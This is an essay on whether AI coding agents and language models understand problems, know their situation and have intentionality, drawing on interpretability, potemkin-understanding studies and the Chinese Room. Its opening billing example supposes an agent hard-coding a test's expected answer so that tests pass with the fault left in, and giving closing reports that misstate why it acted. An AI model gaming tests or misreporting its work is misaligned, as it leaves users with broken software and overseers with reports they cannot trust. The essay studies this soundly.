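# Whether a machine that solves complex problems can know why it acts and what world it operates in

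## What would a problem-solving machine have to know about itself and its world?

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a computer program with little or no human help. The model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Ordinary software around it lets it open, change and run files. Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice when their monthly subscription is due on the 31st and the next month is shorter. An engineer gives the agent the program's repository (its folder of code) and a set of tests, small programs that check the billing program's output. One test fails. The agent reads the code, changes a line in the function that calculates renewal dates, runs the tests, gets a new failure, changes a second line, and stops when every test passes. In its closing message, the agent says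 that the function mishandled short months and that the calculation is now correct.

The agent has solved the problem it was given. Several things remain open all the same.

One question is whether the machine understands the program at all, including how the renewal date depends on the length of the month and what else in the program depends on the renewal date. It could have passed the same tests by trying edits until one worked.

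The machine would also have to know its situation. The repository may belong to a company that will charge real customers tonight, or a researcher may have built it to test models. The files could be identical in both cases, and complete knowledge of date arithmetic would not help the machine tell them apart.

It is also unclear whether the agent's aim is to repair the fault or to make the tests pass. The two usually require the same edits, but the agent could hard-code the one answer that the failing test expects, so that a customer who joined on 31 January pays once in February. Every test would then pass, but a customer who joined on 31 March would still pay twice.

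Last, the closing message could describe the code correctly but still be wrong about why the agent made the edit. Perhaps the model produced a repair that is common in its training text, and the remark about short months played no part in the choice.

Poor performance is no longer a reason to set these questions aside. In November 2026, Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested sixteen language models on a puzzle game in which the player programs a grid of tiny processors, each with room for fifteen lines of code. Human players had spent a decade improving their solutions on a public leaderboard, which ranks programs by speed, processors used and number of instructions. The models had 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle and were not shown the leaderboard. On 18 of the 55 puzzles, they found a total of 133 programs that no recorded solution beat on all three scores at once, including three that set speed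 records. The record-breaking programs can't have been copied from the leaderboard. Human players improved on most of the models' programs within days.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to a short news report, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). The agents had up to twelve hours to improve working programs, which were scored with hidden tests. Hidden tests matter for the billing case because they rule out one shortcut, writing in the answers to tests the agent has seen. But they do not show what the agent was aiming at, or whether it could tell that someone was scoring it.

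### Systems that have one and lack another

Older, simpler systems show that a machine can accurately report why it acted while having almost no information about the world it operates in. A conventional chess program searches through a vast number of continuations, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best prospects. The strongest such programs beat every human player. Their record of the board is exact, but it contains nothing about the opponent, the hall, or whether the game is a championship or a test. Yet an operator can make the program print the line of play and the score on which it based its choice, and the printout will be accurate because it comes from the calculation that picked the move. A language model that plays the same move and adds a paragraph about controlling the centre gives a fuller explanation, but there is less assurance that the explanation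 reflects how it chose the move.

A thermostat has almost the opposite profile. It responds to the temperature of the room it is in and switches the heating on and off to hold a set level, which some philosophers count as a minimal sort of goal. But it doesn't solve problems in any serious sense, and it can't explain why it acts.

The best-known example of apparent skill without insight is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female makes a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it home and lays her eggs beside it, so that the grubs hatch next to fresh food. Before pulling the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside as if to check the burrow. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge described what happens if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. He wrote that this once happened forty times.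 The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett retold the story over some thirty years.

The story poorly summarizes what observers found. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported a second colony of the same species in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American species over several days, and their wasp dropped the inspection after four removals, then after four again, then after seven. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although it appeared in the same paragraph of the book from which he seems to have taken the anecdote.

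The fullest trial Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to fifteen different positions between two and eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Some digger wasps use the burrow to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grasp the prey. Brockmann thought the fixed routine was an adaptation to prey that jams easily when the wasp drags it in backwards.

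Twelve of the 31 wasps did go on repeating themselves, so the example still illustrates how impressive behaviour could be mere routine. It does not support the sweeping conclusion that generations of readers drew from it. A small change in circumstances can expose a routine behind impressive behaviour, but one such failure does not show that the behaviour is only routine. The second colony is probably a reason for the same caution about a coding agent caught in a foolish loop.

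### Competence without comprehension

Dennett calls this kind of skill "competence without comprehension". Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, drew the idea from Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Darwin's theory explains how well-designed organisms can arise without a designer who knows how to make them. Before there were electronic computers, "computers" were people, many with degrees in mathematics, who knew what arithmetic was. Turing saw that they didn't need to know this. Each step of a calculation depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of the calculator, so a machine that follows the steps can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

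Dennett found the same pattern in the cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason for the behaviour is that the chick then gets more food, but the chick need not have any idea of this. He called such a reason a "free-floating rationale" because it explains why the behaviour exists although neither the animal nor natural selection has ever represented it. Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) recounts another of his favourite examples, the Australian termite, whose colonies build mounds that regulate temperature and gases without any termite knowing it.

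The notion applies directly to the billing program. There may be an excellent reason for the agent's edit, and training may have favoured such edits because they work, even if nothing in the model represents that reason. An engineer who sees the point of the edit has found a reason for it, but needs separate evidence that the agent made the edit for that reason.

Dennett's phrase allows for degrees of comprehension in machines. As competence grows, he wrote, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it includes no comprehension at all. Nine years later, in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) described comprehension as almost always optional and, where it does occur, as partial and variable even in humans. He thought people first learn to use words and then come to understand them by using them. He still recommended assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension until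 experiments show otherwise.

The primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Dennett quotes, had proposed the opposite. If a chimpanzee behaves as people do, he argued, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes lie behind the behaviour. Common descent supports this argument for chimpanzees. The argument is much weaker for a language model, which shares no ancestry with its users and learned from an enormous amount of their writing. Such training should produce human-sounding output whatever goes on inside the model. Dennett's starting assumption therefore seems better for language models, provided that it remains open to revision.

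### How a language model becomes an agent

How these systems work determines what could count as evidence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the basics. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a huge body of text and code cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text, which often runs to trillions of words. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not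 reliably follow instructions. A second stage, posttraining, adjusts it using examples of good responses and human rankings of its answers.

Some critics infer from the first stage that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. These critics ignore the second stage and treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours reproduction, for example, but the hearts it shaped pump blood. Millière and Buckner are just as wary of inferring ability from success. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training text, or because some superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested.

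Turning such a model into an agent takes a second piece of software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt. Whether such a thing is also an agent in the philosopher's sense is a further question. The paper's agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the code that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model calls for and returns the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete. In the billing case, the model outputs a command to run the tests, and the harness runs them and adds the results to the model's next input. Anything the agent could know about the company, the customers or the date has to come from its training or through the harness.

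The harness can also supply feedback for reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens rewarded behaviour. If the reward is for passing tests, training strengthens edits that pass, including any that leave the fault in place.

Researchers can look beyond the final edit in several ways, such as reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes as working before it answers or acts. This text might mention that February has no 31st day. But the model also wrote the chain of thought, so it needs checking just as the closing message does.

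Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from those numbers. For example, the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer word "cabinet", and a probe can test whether the activations encode that the subject is plural. A successful probe establishes only a correlation, because the model may not use the information the probe finds.

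To find out whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's input or activations. Lasri and colleagues, whose study Millière and Buckner cite, erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at making verbs agree, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. Researchers could test the billing agent the same way. A probe might separate exercises from live repositories, and intervening on that signal would then show whether the agent's edits depend on it.

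### What knowing requires

Knowledge has some minimum conditions. What an agent knows must be true, so an agent that treats an exercise as a live system does not know that the system is live, however reasonable the mistake. The agent must also have some basis for its conclusion, such as evidence or a reliable way of telling, and must not be right by luck. An agent might conclude that the billing repository is an exercise because a folder is called "demo", when the repository is in fact an exercise but the folder name is left over from an old sales presentation. Most philosophers would deny that the agent knows this, even though its conclusion is true and has some basis. They disagree about what else knowledge requires and whether a machine can have beliefs at all, but these conditions already rule out many cases.

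Knowledge also comes in degrees, at least in the sense that matters for judging a machine. A person can know a subject well or badly and can have stronger or weaker grounds for a single fact, though philosophers dispute whether anyone can know the fact itself more or less. Dennett thought there was no principled answer even to how much people need to know to understand their own concepts. An agent that recognises exercises only by their folder names has a slight and fragile grasp of its situation. Its grasp is much firmer if it also notices that the customer records are invented, that the payment service never replies and that the repository has no history, and if it still recognises the exercise when a researcher disguises any one of these signs.

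## When does solving a problem show that one understands it?

A person can know thousands of facts about a subject without understanding it. An engineer who had only memorised every customer's next renewal date would be unable to work out the new dates if the company switched from monthly to quarterly billing. Philosophers generally take understanding to be a grasp of how the parts of something depend on one another, which lets a person work out what would change if one part were different. They disagree about the rest, so the billing agent's passing tests could be proof of understanding, a sign of it or neither, depending on who is right.

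*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts accounts of understanding into two families. In model-based accounts, understanding consists of having something internal, such as a representation that mirrors how the thing understood works. In ability-based accounts, it consists of being able to do certain things, such as make predictions, solve new problems or answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Philosophers in either camp may also require a certain history, so that a system understands strawberries only if its training connects it in the right way to actual strawberries. Some also require experience, so that nobody fully understands another person's grief without having felt something like it.

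Anyone who claims that a machine understands must also specify which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. In the billing case, the network alone cannot run a test, but the network and its harness together can. The agent and the engineer might jointly understand a program that neither understands alone. The thing understood could be date arithmetic, one function or the company's whole billing system.

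### Two predictors of falling objects

Chen and colleagues use an invented example to compare the accounts. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observations and returns the recorded distance. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one assessment, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

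On a model-based account, EQUATION understands more because it contains the relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers from which somebody else could infer it. However, the formula is strictly false of anything falling through air. Some philosophers conclude that understanding does not require truth, since scientists learn a lot from frictionless planes and other idealisations. Their opponents reply that idealisations help because of what they represent accurately.

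The ability-based verdict depends on which abilities count. If only the assessment counts, LOOK-UP does better by seven points. But suppose its table covers only whole seconds. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. For the same fall on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, an operator can change one number in EQUATION and get 5 metres, but LOOK-UP would need a new set of observations. The philosopher James Woodward takes talk of "grasping" to refer to this ability to answer "what if things had been different?", and by that standard EQUATION does much better.

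If understanding requires the right kind of history, either program could qualify better. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to particular falls, including the effects of air resistance. That would support only a narrow understanding of those falls, not of gravity. Nobody has specified where EQUATION's formula came from. Requiring experience doesn't separate the two programs, since presumably neither has any.

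Two scientists could therefore agree on both programs' scores and disagree about which program understands more, because one equates the score with understanding and the other treats it as evidence of understanding. Researchers mostly treat scores as evidence. They test systems on many unfamiliar cases, and when a system fails on those, they credit it with less understanding. A score stops being good evidence once someone optimises a system for it, as happens when reinforcement learning rewards an agent for passing tests. Evidence from inside a system can also mislead. If a student's brain encoded Newton's law but she misapplied it every time, few people would say that she understood it.

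### A machine that stores every conversation

LOOK-UP fails when asked about a time that is not in its table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table with nothing missing. A judge and a machine exchange typed sentences for a fixed period, say an hour. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to type in that time, so only finitely many conversations are possible. Block's imaginary programmers list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns its next line.

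The machine would talk as well as the clever people who wrote its lines. Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence is more than the capacity to converse sensibly, because it also depends on how a system produces its replies. If his argument works, it also refutes any account on which understanding consists only of having the right conversational abilities, however many the account requires.

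The table would be too large to build. Suppose the judge takes 20 turns and has 1,000 sensible things to type at each one, which is a low estimate. The machine would need a reply for each of 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible histories. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per entry, the table would require the atoms of about ten billion Earths.

Block did not think it mattered whether anyone could build the machine. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and such a definition fails if there is a coherent case of something that satisfies it without being intelligent. A critic can answer that we judge the machine unintelligent because we picture a large filing cabinet, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about an object made from ten billion Earths. It is fair to distrust the intuition, but Block asks people to judge the machine's procedure, which is simple at any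 size.

The size of the table matters much more when performance serves as evidence. No physically possible machine could hold long, varied conversations by storing them whole, so a machine that does hold them must exploit some structure in language or the world that makes 10⁶⁰ separate entries unnecessary. This does not show that the machine understands, because it could be combining thousands of crude shortcuts with memorised fragments. The argument does not apply at all when the range of inputs is small. A table giving the first monthly renewal date for every joining day, in ordinary and leap years, has only 731 rows. A coding agent could write out that table and pass every hidden test of those dates.

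### What a network can build instead of a table

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can now see some of what language models use instead of a lookup table. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, and distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation.

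The lowest level of understanding is conceptual understanding, in which a network connects the many appearances of one thing. Researchers can treat the activations in one layer as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space often corresponds to a recognisable subject, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the network registers that subject. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When the researchers set the direction's value to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction influences what the model writes.

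The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, means connecting these concepts in ways that match the facts. For example, a network's weights can map the direction for the bridge to a direction for "in San Francisco", so that mentioning the bridge brings up its location. Some networks also track facts that change, such as the position in a board game.

The highest tier is principled understanding, which a network has when a compact procedure replaces a collection of separate facts, much as EQUATION replaces LOOK-UP. The clearest example comes from a very small network.

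### How a small network learned to add in a circle

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sums that wrap round at 113, so 55 + 71 makes 126, minus 113, or 13. The training data contained only example sums, not the rule.

The full table has 113 × 113, or 12,769, sums. These are few enough to memorise, and at first the network memorised the ones it was trained on. It soon got almost every training sum right but did badly on the sums that the researchers had held back. After some 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

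As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, the finished circuit first turns each number into an angle. A full circle stands for 113, so the number a becomes the angle 2πa/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. It uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the angle increases k times as fast, so the angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113.

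The circuit then adds the two angles using standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These need only multiplication, addition and subtraction, which the network's layers can carry out. The network never has to subtract 113, because 55 steps round the circle followed by another 71 end at the same point as 13 steps.

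Finally, the circuit gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score measures how close the combined angle comes to the starting point when turned back by c steps. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

On a single slow circle, this score barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. For 55 + 71 at frequency 1, the answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 each score 0.998. Doubling the frequency lowers those two slightly, to 0.994, but raises 69 and 70, on the far side of the original circle, to 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles rules out 69 and 70, because they score almost −1 on the slow one. A much higher frequency separates the neighbours more clearly, with 12 and 14 scoring about −0.61 at frequency 40. The trained network added the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer scored high on all five.

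Nanda and colleagues checked this account by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They switched off the circuit to see how well the network did from memory, and switched off everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The circuit had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised sums. Training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions, and the jump in accuracy came when this penalty removed the memorised sums.

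Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the circuit has the marks of principled understanding, since it brings thousands of facts under one true principle and extends to new cases. That seems right if the claim is kept narrow. If the network understands anything, it understands only addition that wraps at 113. Nobody can ask it how to add when numbers wrap at 114, which a child who understood clocks could probably work out. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallized", because it is fixed once training ends. They contrast it with "fluid" understanding, which means finding a new principle while working on a new problem.

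### Good circuits among crude ones

Large language models contain circuits of comparable sophistication, but Beckmann and Queloz warn that these operate alongside much cruder mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is around 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they produce the answer, 95. Such a system combines many mechanisms that differ widely in competence and rarely interact.

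A model's worse mechanisms sometimes override its better ones. Researchers have identified a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. The premises "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" imply that some apples are institutions, however absurd that sounds. Models are less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and fruit, because mechanisms that respond to the subject matter outweigh the logical circuit.

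Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz cite, distinguished weights used for many different inputs from weights that matter only for particular inputs. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and factual recall but left logical reasoning largely intact.

People use shortcuts too, so a mixture does not by itself rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ in that they can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases, though it is doubtful that people do this often. The mixture still weakens the inference from success to understanding. The billing agent may contain a good circuit for date arithmetic but have produced its edit by another method, and a passing test would not show which it used.

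### Correct definitions and wrong examples

If good and crude mechanisms coexist in a model, it should sometimes handle a concept well in one task and badly in a closely related one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

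Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can sample a tiny part of what a student might do with a concept and still work, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to each valid use and 0 to each invalid one, with f₀ as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f₀ on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f₀ on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades put up to look like real settlements. Exams designed for people are therefore sound tests of machines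 if machines can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

To find out whether they do, the researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined. They misclassified about 27.5% of examples, failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example meeting certain conditions, and failed 40% of those that asked them to edit one. (The published classification figure is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 1.)

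They also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so about 1.5% of the time. In another test, however, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its answers. Here o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o's.

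*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises several objections to the study. Students memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. The study had no human comparison group. Its examples of psychological biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and expert labels for such posts are open to dispute. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, but it then halves the generation and editing figures, which the researchers had not doubled.

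The most serious of these problems is the missing human comparison group. A "potemkin" is supposed to be a pattern of errors that no human would show, and this cannot be established without such a group. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry about definitions. In a simulation, they required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, but this only modestly improved the prediction of later success. Even the critic on LessWrong accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, and doubts that people who could define the concepts would fail as often.

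### The same test on newer models

The models in that study were old by late 2026. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to test fluid understanding, because the rules are, at least in principle, new to the solver.

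For each of 400 puzzles, models had to solve the puzzle and pass five further tests of its rule: write it as a program, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a grid that could have produced it. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. On fifty newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the original puzzles, more than nine points below MiniMax M2.5, but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax.

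Beger and colleagues point out that part of the drop is arithmetic, since a solver with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. They therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared giving it five different tests with repeating one test five times. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated test did so in 20.2%. Varying the tests thus found some failures that repetition missed, but most failures seem to come from simple unreliability. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) also suggests this, reporting that Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, solved at least one of ten versions of a puzzle in 93% of cases but all ten in only 23%.

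Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. This figure is low largely because of how the researchers selected the cases, since a correct program and an incorrect answer can hardly agree. It does rule out that most of the wrong answers came from faithfully applying the written rule. Each test also ran in a fresh session, so the model could not see its program and may have inferred a different rule the second time. There is still no proper human comparison, because the researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it and did not run a formal study of people.

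The billing agent's closing message about short months is a correct definition, and an engineer can easily check whether the agent can use it. She could ask for a new test that would expose the same fault, hide the fault in another function, or offer a repair that looks right but fails in leap years. An agent that repeatedly wrote the test, found the fault and rejected the repair would have given much better evidence of understanding than one that had passed the original tests a hundred times.

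### Does understanding require consciousness?

Some philosophers would say that no such test could be enough. They argue that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and that storing or computing the right relations does not amount to grasping them. They also hold that grasping is conscious, as when a proof suddenly makes sense to a reader. They conclude that language models understand nothing because they have no conscious experience.

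Few people would dispute that understanding involves grasping connections, but "grasp" is a metaphor. On Woodward's reading, it means being able to say what would happen if things were different, a definition that does not include consciousness. Anyone who argues that understanding requires consciousness needs a reason to read "grasp" as a conscious state instead.

The usual reason for thinking that understanding requires experience is that experience seems to add something to it. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. She seems to understand the fact better than before, and perhaps in a way that a being without experience never could. But it doesn't follow that she had no understanding before she saw them. Feeling that one understands something is also a poor guide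 to whether one does, since people can follow a lecture with ease and then fail to explain it.

An engineer still understands date arithmetic while she is asleep, which raises a further difficulty for the argument. A defender can reply that she could wake up and think it through consciously, so understanding requires a capacity for conscious thought, even if it is not in use. This position is coherent, but its defenders then have to explain what conscious thinking contributes beyond the abilities that come with it.

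The view that understanding requires experience is more plausible for some subjects than for others. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is, the daughter may use the word correctly but lack an experience that seems to matter to the understanding itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here the experience might be only a cause of understanding. Perhaps nobody can build an accurate internal model of love without having felt it, but the understanding lies in the model.

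The claim that language models have no experience is also less certain than it looks. No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and there is no accepted way to measure it, so anyone who denies that a model is conscious is relying on a judgement of plausibility. That judgement may well be right, but any argument that depends on it is at least as uncertain.

The requirement has little appeal for the billing program, because the length of February doesn't depend on what anything feels like. It has more appeal for understanding how a customer feels when she finds that the company has charged her twice.

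## Can a machine's words and internal states be about anything?

The billing agent's closing message mentions short months, and the engineer who reads it takes it to be about February and its neighbouring months. Whether the message is also about those months for the agent is a question about intentionality, the property of being about something. Despite its name, intentionality has no special link with intending to act. For example, a fear of spiders has intentionality because it is about spiders.

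Franz Brentano brought the term "intentionality", which means being about something, into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental state has an object and that nothing purely physical does. The object need not exist. A customer's hope for a refund is about a refund even if the company never sends one. Ordinary physical relations, such as kicking a ball, require the object to exist.

Some physical things seem to be about something. A map of Paris is about Paris, but only because people drew it to find their way there and read it by shared conventions. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A person's own thoughts are the standard example of original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A letter lost in the post still has derived intentionality, because it is about whatever its writer had in mind. So a Fortnightly Review essay on the philosopher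 John Searle seems to go too far when it describes written language as meaning only what a reader understands by it.

In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him. Putnam concluded that the track does not depict Churchill, and therefore that resemblance alone does not make one thing represent another. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, adds the case of a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose but means nothing by the signs. Krzanowski thinks that language models, even if they were conscious, would also mean nothing by their words.

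The copier still differs from the ant because scribes once used those hieroglyphs to say something, while nobody ever used the ant's track that way. A copied inscription about a pharaoh is therefore still about that pharaoh.

A language model's text has at least derived intentionality, since people read it. Its activations are harder to explain this way because users never see them. If the activations are about anything, it must be because of something other than a reader.

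### The Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that a computer's symbols are about nothing. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in pieces of Chinese writing, and he follows English rules that tell him which shapes to pass back. His replies convince Chinese speakers that he understands the language. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

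He later set out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough, on their own, to produce contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough, on its own, to produce a mind.

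Few philosophers dispute the second premise. Searle meant the room to support the third, and proponents of the "systems reply" deny that it does. They argue that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, doing every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but Searle argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

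A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now has two sets of abilities in his head. He can write a good answer in Chinese when asked what the last message was about, yet say in English that he has no idea. His denial in English is poor evidence about the process that produces the Chinese. Searle found this view absurd, but the memorising story does not refute it. However, the systems reply does not explain what would make the whole system's symbols be about anything.

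The "robot reply" is meant to fill that gap. If the computer controls a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a hamburger can have a regular connection with hamburgers. Searle first answered that adding causal relations with the world to the formal operations means giving up the claim he was attacking. He then argued that the addition doesn't help, because some of the symbols entering the room could come from a camera, and some of those leaving it could drive the robot's legs, without the man knowing either fact or learning what any symbol means.

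His first answer is correct, and it limits what the argument can prove. Every real computer stands in causal relations to other things, so a machine running a program could have states with content even if premise 3 is true. The second answer again relies on what the man knows, but he is only one part of the system, and we don't expect a single cell in the visual cortex to know what a hamburger is.

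The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that trained networks defeat Searle's argument that a computer's symbol manipulations "have only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they follow rules of form but mean nothing. Wright accepts that this was arguably true of the programs of 1980. Unlike Searle's rulebook, a language model gives each word a position in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. In Wright's toy version, one axis stands for how deadly an animal is and the other for its speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and training produces the positions without anyone entering them.

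National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) argues that Searle's thought experiment uses Chinese to make the symbols absolutely alien to the man in the room, so that no amount of handling them could give him a hint of their meaning. Language models cast doubt on that assumption. They start with symbols that are just as alien, but the patterns in which the symbols occur contain a great deal of information about how meanings are related.

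Even so, Wright's map does not refute premise 3. He labeled the axes himself, and the same three pairs of numbers could be the weights and prices of three parcels. In 1990 Searle extended his argument to networks by replacing the room with a gym full of people who speak no Chinese. Each person does the work of one part of a network, and Searle argued that nobody in the gym understands Chinese either. The man in the room could even run a language model by hand, using ordinary arithmetic, if he had a list of its weights. A small model has about 7 billion weights, so at one multiplication per second he would need over 200 years to produce a single token.

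Wright's point makes the systems reply more plausible, because the system now contains a detailed structure that could be part of understanding. But it doesn't explain what connects that structure to animals rather than parcels.

### Learning words from other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words that need defining. Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of words in the ability to recognise things through the senses, and defining the rest in terms of those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can identify the first zebra she sees.

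In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is brilliant at finding patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

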